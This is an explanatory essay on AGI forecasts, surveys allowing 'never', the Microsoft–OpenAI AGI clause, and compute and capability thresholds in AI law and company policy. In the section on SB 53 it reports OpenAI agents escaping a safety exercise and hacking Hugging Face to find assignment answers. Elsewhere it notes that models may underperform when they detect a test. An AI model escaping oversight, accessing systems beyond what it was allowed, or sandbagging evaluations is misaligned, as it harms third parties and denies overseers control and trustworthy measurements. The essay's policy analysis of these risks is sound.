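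They also argue that nobody knows how to build AGI, since anyone who did would have built it already, and that we have no reason to expect machines to discover how. But people can know how to build something before they have the materials, as engineers did with the moon rocket. Machines also regularly do what their makers can't. For example, the programmers of the first champion chess computer couldn't have beaten the world champion.

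Hattiangadi and colleagues say that Chan and colleagues predict fully automated AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues are more cautious than that. They describe an extrapolation in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and say people should take the possibility of full automation within a few years seriously. The complaint that writing code is hardly enough for an explosion is fair, but METR's assessment, published the day after the reply, is about the pace of progress itself.

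The claims that AI is taking over AI research and that a feedback loop exists therefore hold up well. The premise that the loop can overcome its obstacles is plausible but unproven, because the estimates of r are uncertain and the growth in chips probably inflates them. The reply's claim that nobody can specify the path also holds up, but its claim that an explosion is extremely improbable does not.

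### Signs of a slope and signs of a turning point

A faster pace alone doesn't show that AI has passed a turning point. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models. That acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, and it happened when AI did little of the research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling it found comes on top of the 2024 acceleration.

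We should also expect progress to accelerate while AI takes over more of the work, whatever the value of r. Suppose a bakery replaces its hand mixers with machines, one each month. Its output grows faster than before, but this source of growth ends once every mixer is a machine. In 2026, AI was still taking over more of the work at Anthropic. The evidence will be most informative later, when AI does nearly all the research and its share can't rise much further.

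| What to observe | If automation is a gradual slope | If it is a turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress after AI does nearly all the research | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |
| Time per doubling of software efficiency, with a fixed stock of chips | Stays the same or gets longer | Gets shorter each time |
| Progress if a company stops buying chips and hiring | Slows down | Still accelerates |
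| Steps that need people, such as judging unclear results | Take up more and more of the schedule | Stop holding up the work |

The third row comes closest to the self-sustaining loop defined in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), in which progress would accelerate without any growth in computation or human researchers. Nobody can observe this directly, because companies keep adding both. Tadepalli adds that researchers don't agree on how to measure the automation of AI research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of computation, which may offer indirect evidence because it should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows.

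Public models may also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make a continuing acceleration look more likely. If the loop became much stronger, the gap between a company's internal models and its public ones would probably grow, and outsiders would learn about it late.

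Even insiders can have trouble telling how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning line at the time.

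The point where r matters would be even harder to spot. If AI took over all research tomorrow with r = 1.2 and no initial speed-up, successive doublings of software efficiency would take 4.5, 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 months. The pace of progress would take about 21 months to double, and software would by then be 64 times as efficient. METR had great difficulty measuring a change that large at Anthropic, and the top of its interval for the company's speed-up is nearly twice the bottom. With the figures that Chan and colleagues use, the pace would double in nine or ten months.

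## How forecasts separate never, later and soon

Someone who thinks AGI is impossible and someone who expects it in 2090 will both say that it won't arrive by 2035. A forecast can distinguish their views only if it includes the chance that AGI never arrives. Few forecasts do, so readers can easily mistake a prediction of "later" for one of "never".

### The chance of never

Forecasters usually give a cumulative probability, the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year. For someone who is sure that AGI will come eventually, this rises toward 100%. If there is a chance n that AGI never comes, it levels off at 1 − n:

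P(AGI by year t) = (1 − n) · C(t),

where C(t) is the chance of arrival by year t if AGI arrives at all.

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI never arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035 if it arrives at all. Her overall chance of arrival by 2035 is 0.7 × 50% = 35%. Let C(t) be her chance that AGI arrives by year t, assuming it arrives at all. Her overall median, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is when 0.7 × C(t) = 50%, so C(t) has to reach about 71%. The later dates in this table are invented.

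| Year | Chance if AGI ever arrives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 35% |
| 2045 | 71% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 63% |
| 2100 | 99% | 69% |

Ana wouldn't give AGI a 90% chance of arriving by any year, however distant. If she thought AGI would probably never arrive, she wouldn't have a median date either, but she could still give it a 20% chance of arriving by 2035.

Ben is certain that AGI will come but expects slower progress than Ana does, so he also gives a 35% chance by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Their forecasts differ only in the distant future, where Ben's probability keeps rising and Ana's stops at 70%. Reporting only their median dates would hide this disagreement.

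"Never" can have several causes. AGI might be impossible or too expensive, governments might ban it permanently, or a war might destroy the industry that makes the chips. In many surveys, respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption, which rules out the war and perhaps the ban.

### Surveys that allowed "never"

In 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. They voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 41% said never and 41% said in more than fifty years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports these results, which came from the organizers. "Every other aspect" is a demanding standard, since it might include emotions or consciousness. Only 14% said that people would never understand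 the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. Respondents estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or "never".

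| Probability | Median year | Share who ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2040 | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2075 | 16.5% |

Ana would have named a year for the first two and ticked "never" for the third. So the 16.5% saw more than a 10% chance that such a machine would never exist, but most of them didn't think it impossible. Only the 4.1% thought "never" more likely than not.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. If they left them out of the medians too, 2075 is the middle answer among the 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 people's answers as later than any named year would put the median about 60% of the way through the named years, from earliest to latest, which is probably later than 2075.

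Surveys may miss people who reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't answered, but only three did, too few to show whether the majority who hadn't responded were more skeptical.

The largest published survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had no "never" option. In October 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, about 15% of those it contacted. If someone typed "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, the team recorded the answer as 100 million years.

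Published averages show roughly how often that happened. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers to a question about when there would be a 90% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 100 years, but the mean was about a million. If one answer in every hundred were 100 million years, that would be enough to produce this mean, so only about 1% can have written in "never". That is far below the 16.5% in the earlier survey, even though doing every occupation is much harder than doing most. The two surveys had different respondents, but the missing box probably explains part of the difference, since some skeptics may have written 500 years instead of "never".

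The analysis can also hide a partial belief in "never". Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers. Every such curve eventually approaches 100%, so none can level off at 70% as Ana's does. Adamczewski found that when the curve couldn't match all three of a person's answers, it tended to match two and barely reflect the one at 10% or 90%. For example, one person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. For someone like Ana, the poorly matched answer could easily be the one that expresses her belief in "never".

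Adamczewski found that one cluster of researchers put the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100 near 0%, while another put it near 100%. Even for 2500, a skeptical minority gives probabilities low enough to keep the average forecast well below the median. The average doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

More recent panels mostly ask about fixed dates, so their answers can't separate "later" from "never". *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement of a large expert panel that began in 2025, reports that the average expert gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. A commenter objects that the announcement misreports what the experts answered. Even if the figures are right, slow progress to 2030 could be followed by AGI in 2045 or by no AGI ever.

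### Doubts about scaling

In a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). People often cite this survey as evidence that experts don't believe in AGI.

Someone who doubts that scaling is enough to build AGI may still think another method will work. Similarly, an engineer in 1930 could have doubted that bigger propellers would take an aircraft past the speed of sound and still expected supersonic flight. A researcher might give scaling a 10% chance of being enough and a new method an 80% chance of producing AGI by 2050. Chollet, for example, has argued that the emphasis on language models set AGI back by five to ten years, which assumes that researchers can make progress toward it.

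Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the same combination of views. Asked which approaches would contribute most, about a third of respondents included methods that were still completely unknown, yet the survey's median date was 2040.

It is also unclear what counts as scaling up current approaches. The agents of late 2026 are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, but developers have added hidden reasoning, better harnesses and a great deal of training on practical tasks. One researcher might call that scaling and another a new approach, so they could give opposite answers while expecting the same progress.

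### How wording moves the dates

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the answers should be about the same because an occupation is made of tasks.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgery, may have made respondents more cautious. Respondents may also have assumed that an occupation is automated only when employers adopt the machines, although they were instructed to ignore adoption. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

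Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the researchers received fixed probabilities and estimated the years, while the other half received fixed years and estimated the probabilities. For tasks, the first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

The earlier date for tasks gets most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both. He recommends combining the two questions, which puts the median researcher's estimate at a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

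Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. These differences make it hard to settle on a single date for AGI. If rewording a question moves the answer by 69 years, researchers need to define AGI before they can use a survey to estimate when it will arrive.

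### Who expects what in late 2026

Most of the best-known public disagreements are between "soon" and "later". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August.

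In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters, who include Kokotajlo, also give chances of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. News readers could easily be confused, because Voss was still reporting in October that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back to 2034, a figure from January.

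The change was mainly due to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times faster. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations and a revised version of the model, which mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

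Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their apparently strong agreement could reflect a shared error. A speed-up at the low end of METR's range would remove much of the reason for the new dates. Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and couldn't establish why the old model had failed.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, also changed his mind in November. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His forecast therefore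 overlaps with Kokotajlo's more than their median dates suggest.

Gary Marcus is harder to classify because his main claims aren't about dates. He disputes what counts as AGI, and his view that AI needs explicit symbols is about how to build it, not whether it can be built. He did bet on a date in his ten-task wager with Miles Brundage, taking the skeptical side.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Main disagreement with the others |
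|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Speed |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Speed |
| Erdil | Full automation, with a median date of 2040 | Speed |
| Marcus | AI won't pass his ten-task test by the end of 2027 | Definition and method, then speed |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No machine ever achieves AGI | Possibility |

Williams describes three claims that many people in AI safety accept: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Each combines a claim about the direction of AI with one about its speed and scale, a distinction that is useful for sorting forecasts. Williams is skeptical about the speed and scale, but he thinks the best skeptical arguments don't challenge the direction.

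A skeptic who doubts the speed would move the probabilities in Ana's forecast to later years, while one who doubts the direction would lower the level they can reach. One who doubts the scale expects a less powerful result, such as AI that is superhuman at programming but mediocre at management. In the table, only Landgrebe and Smith clearly doubt the direction. Williams adds that none of the skeptical arguments is decisive, so skeptics should allow that the fast forecasts might be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

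### The track record

According to Williams, superforecasters (people with a proven record of successful prediction) in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

One surprise isn't enough to discredit a forecaster, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. Repeated surprises in the same direction are more worrying. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months usually took between six and 18.

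Todd was more optimistic than most, but he still greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. He forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

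Some of the worst forecasts were about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. A year later, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. In late 2025 the median member of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt had predicted this kind of rapid progress in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

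Researchers may also overestimate how hard their own work is to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last machines could take over, respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs.

Many of these misses probably share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If most forecasters did the same, a dozen bad benchmark forecasts may amount to only one or two separate mistakes. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which somewhat supports the view that adoption takes much longer than invention.

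People who predicted fast progress have also been wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as the scenario had described, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but hospitals still needed radiologists long after 2021.

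Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours suggests that her January forecast was fairly accurate, although the figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

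Success with short-term questions does not show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well at predicting what happened in 2025.

### What misses mean for claims of impossibility

The superforecasters misjudged how fast AI would progress. They gave a low probability to one achievement by one date, and they could have done so even if they were certain that AGI would come eventually. Their miss is a reason to distrust confident claims that AI won't do something soon, but it doesn't directly show that a claim of impossibility is false.

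How much a surprise should affect someone's belief in "never" depends on what they would have expected if AGI were impossible. Suppose Ana had thought that the mathematical proofs of 2026 had a 30% chance of happening if AGI is possible and only a 10% chance if it isn't. After seeing them, she should reduce her 30% chance of "never" to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 12.5%.

Her 30% shouldn't change if she had already thought the proofs equally likely in both cases, perhaps because mathematics, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. But a skeptic can't fairly adopt that view only after the proofs appear.

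No date can confirm that AGI is impossible. The longer AGI fails to arrive, the more likely it is that it never will, but it might just be late. If 2035 passes without AGI, Ana's chance of "never" should rise from 30% to 46% (0.3/0.65), and if 2060 passes, to 81%. She could also decide that her dates were wrong and push them back. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when people make them.

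If AGI arrives, that will disprove the claim that it never will and confirm the claim that it eventually will, but its absence by any given date can't settle either claim. A prediction with a date and a clear test can be proved right or wrong, which is why the bet between Marcus and Brundage is useful. At the end of 2027, it will show which of them was wrong, though it won't settle whether AGI is possible.

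## Thresholds written into contracts, laws and company rules

The most serious attempt so far to use AGI as a formal threshold was a deal between Microsoft and OpenAI worth billions of dollars. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but only until OpenAI built AGI. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026, five months before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

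### The AGI clause

Under the original arrangement, which OpenAI described on a web page about its corporate structure, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license and other commercial terms would "only apply to pre-AGI technology". This fitted OpenAI's stated mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit, but it also let OpenAI make a declaration from which it had the most to gain. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

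The companies had also agreed on a financial test. According to a press report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. The report was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

Profit is easier to check than general intelligence but does not measure it. A mediocre chatbot with a billion subscribers at $10 a month would bring in $120 billion a year and could eventually pass this test. A system that outperformed every scientist alive would earn nothing if OpenAI never released it. And because the test was about what the systems *could* earn, someone still had to judge whether they could earn enough.

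In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement that called for a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced then with those Microsoft (2026) announced the following April.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
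| Microsoft's license to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Mostly through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Through any cloud |

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would still have gained from a verified declaration and Microsoft would have lost. The panel changed who made the final decision, but the announcement didn't define AGI, so the experts would have faced the usual disagreements. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI under these terms in September 2026, based on GPT-6 Astra. The panel might have had to decide which of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores to count, with years of payments depending on the decision.

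Willison's chronology includes a February 2026 statement that the arrangements for AGI were unchanged. Those arrangements ended two months later, when Microsoft announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and didn't mention AGI. The Decoder reported that the controversial clause had been removed.

The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds. Still, they had a strong incentive to define the trigger precisely and could afford expert help, and they settled on fixed dates instead. Fixed dates work well for payments because neither company suffers much if AGI comes two years before or after the payments stop. They don't work for safety rules, because a rule against dangerous AI that takes effect in 2030 is too late if the dangerous AI arrives in 2028.

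### A ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They count an AI system as superintelligent if it meets either of two conditions:

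- It has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
- It is able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The first condition describes AGI rather than superintelligence, since a system only has to *match* people. It may describe products already on sale. A regulator would have to choose which people to compare the system with and how many domains count as a broad range, and definitions of AGI leave both choices open. A prosecutor could make a good case that several models from 2026 meet the condition if the comparison is with an average adult on office tasks, but none of them would meet it if the comparison is with experts in every profession.

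The wording about easy modification makes sense because without it a company could leave out one component and add it after the inspection. But it also makes the boundary harder to find. OpenAI's own harness raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points, and a regulator can't test a model with every harness someone might build later.

The second condition is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't require breadth. But nobody can test it directly, because a conclusive test would mean causing the catastrophe. Regulators would have to rely on smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into a simulated power grid, and then judge how those abilities add up. "Undermining" is also much weaker than "overthrowing". A program that spreads convincing lies about an election arguably undermines a government without threatening humanity.

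An earlier Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, set a stricter definition. A system had to work independently for long periods toward broad goals, perform at human level across most domains, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Requiring all three makes the definition less likely to cover existing products, but it could also exclude an extremely dangerous system that lacks one of them.

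Legislators often write broad words into a statute and leave the details to an agency, as they have in American competition law for more than a century. Sanders and Casar would give their agency a board of scientific advisers, who could turn "a broad range" into a list of tests. But American courts can strike down criminal laws if people have to guess what those laws prohibit. A developer facing 20 years in prison would also want to know whether a model was legal before training it. Both of the bill's conditions concern what a system can do, which developers often discover only after training it.

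The final wording may be better. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't public when the legislation was announced, and Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in its press release.

### Counting operations

European and Californian lawmakers avoided these problems by basing their thresholds on an input, the amount of computation used in training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The California Department of Technology says the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original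 training.

A developer can estimate the number in advance. For a language model, the initial training takes about

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵. The European rules would therefore cover it and the Californian ones wouldn't.

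SB 53 requires the Department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A count of operations does well on all three criteria, unlike a test such as "matches human performance." Lawmakers expected the most dangerous abilities to appear first in the most expensive models, so they used expense to decide which models to examine. Neither threshold is meant to mark the arrival of AGI.

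California also sets a revenue threshold. A developer that passes only the computing threshold has to publish a fairly general report on each model, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. One that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company decides what the plan contains. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law is meant to collect evidence about the risks so that later laws can be better. A rough threshold does less harm in a law with that purpose than in one that sends people to prison for crossing it.

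To collect evidence, regulators still need the right threshold for reporting incidents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 after more than a thousand of them escaped from a safety exercise to find answers to their assignment. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider this serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Regulators could learn from near misses like this one before anyone dies. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill.

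### Anthropic's disclosure

The computing threshold works only as long as the most capable models also use the most computation. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed on social media that the figure included reinforcement learning.

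Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were therefore not "frontier models" in California's sense, though some were among the best in the world. The law may still cover Anthropic, because training one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes a company a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. But a rival that trained only efficient models, all below the threshold, could match some of Anthropic's best work without being covered by the law.

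Algorithmic progress makes this problem worse every year. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. California's legislators acknowledge in the text of their law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks too.

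Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many more developers. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in that time therefore takes about 32,000 chips, while 10²⁵ takes 3,200 and 10²⁴ only 320. Few organizations own 32,000 such chips, and inspectors could plausibly keep track of them, but thousands of organizations could own or rent 320.

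This matters even more for international agreements than for California. BackslashN describes a plan that would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. The plan fails if clusters too small to watch can also use them dangerously. BackslashN suspects that this will happen soon and may already have happened. The disclosure suggests that inspectors would have less time than they thought, but it doesn't establish that the plan is already failing or soon will, since 10²⁶ operations still take an enormous cluster.

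European law handles this problem somewhat better. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Both provisions require some of the judgment that the numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring a different quantity, the loss at the end of pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had reinforcement learning. The loss is

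L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ),

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is typically one in eight, the loss is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

A limit based on loss would still apply to efficient models, because better algorithms lower loss just as more chips do. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could keep its loss constant and still make its models much better at both. Kaplan supports sharing loss measurements and published Anthropic's own curve, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

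### Separate triggers for separate dangers

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed tripwires for particular abilities. He suggested watching for six. An AI might be able to:

- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- help a modest state weapons program build far deadlier ones
- make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper
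- greatly strengthen a modest state's hacking operations
- greatly speed up the discovery of serious, unknown software flaws
- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it

None of these thresholds requires general intelligence. A model could cross the first and still be unable to plan a holiday. A company could match its response to the danger, for example by screening biology questions after the first threshold and restricting access to the model's parameters after the fourth, without having to decide whether it had built AGI.

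The largest companies have adopted the same approach. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One way to reach the Critical level is for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. These thresholds are much more specific than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, though applying the High level still requires a judgment about how useful a good engineer is.

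In 2024 Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at a model that could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it admitted that the model scored so highly on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools.

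METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report from the same month. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. By August, Anthropic was instead considering whether AI had doubled the speed of its research.

The new question is arguably better, since a government has more reason to care about the pace of AI progress than about the jobs of junior researchers. But the threshold began as a set of tests and had come to depend on the opinions of the 16 employees. They knew the work better than any outside examiner could, but they worked for a company that wanted to release its model.

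Lawmakers have begun to write similar triggers. In November 2026, an official report on California's AI law recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported the same week in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that a revised federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

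The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as an AI designing its own successor "without human input". If that wording became law, a company could avoid it by having an engineer click to approve each design. A graded measure would be harder to evade. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, along with how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Legislators could impose different duties when AI's share of the research reaches 50%, 90% and 99%.

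### One line or several

Traffic law uses both fixed limits and general standards. A speed limit is crude, since 70 miles an hour is safe on an empty motorway and dangerous in fog, but drivers know when they are breaking it and a camera can prove it. The offense of dangerous driving fits the harm much better, but lawyers can argue at length about whether someone committed it.

Like a speed limit, a single measurable threshold is practical to agree on and enforce. Rival governments could agree on a number even if they disagree about what intelligence is, and inspectors could count chips without reading anyone's secret code. A model might perform below its ability when it detects a test, but that doesn't change how much computation its developer used. A company would also have to change a single public threshold openly.

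Several specific thresholds are easier to weaken than a single one because a company can revise them one at a time, and each revision may look reasonable. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. One of them may have judged the danger correctly, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company revised a threshold to fix a mistake or because the change suited it. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

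More tests also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of triggering each of six independent tests, it has about a 26% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). After a few false alarms, a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to loosen the tests.

But a single threshold can fail completely if it measures the wrong thing. The $100 billion test could have failed this way, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is starting to. With several thresholds, the others still work when one fails. The two approaches can also be combined, using a low computing threshold to select models for testing and separate capability thresholds to set the precautions each model needs. The computing threshold then only has to avoid missing dangerous models, and catching some harmless ones matters much less.

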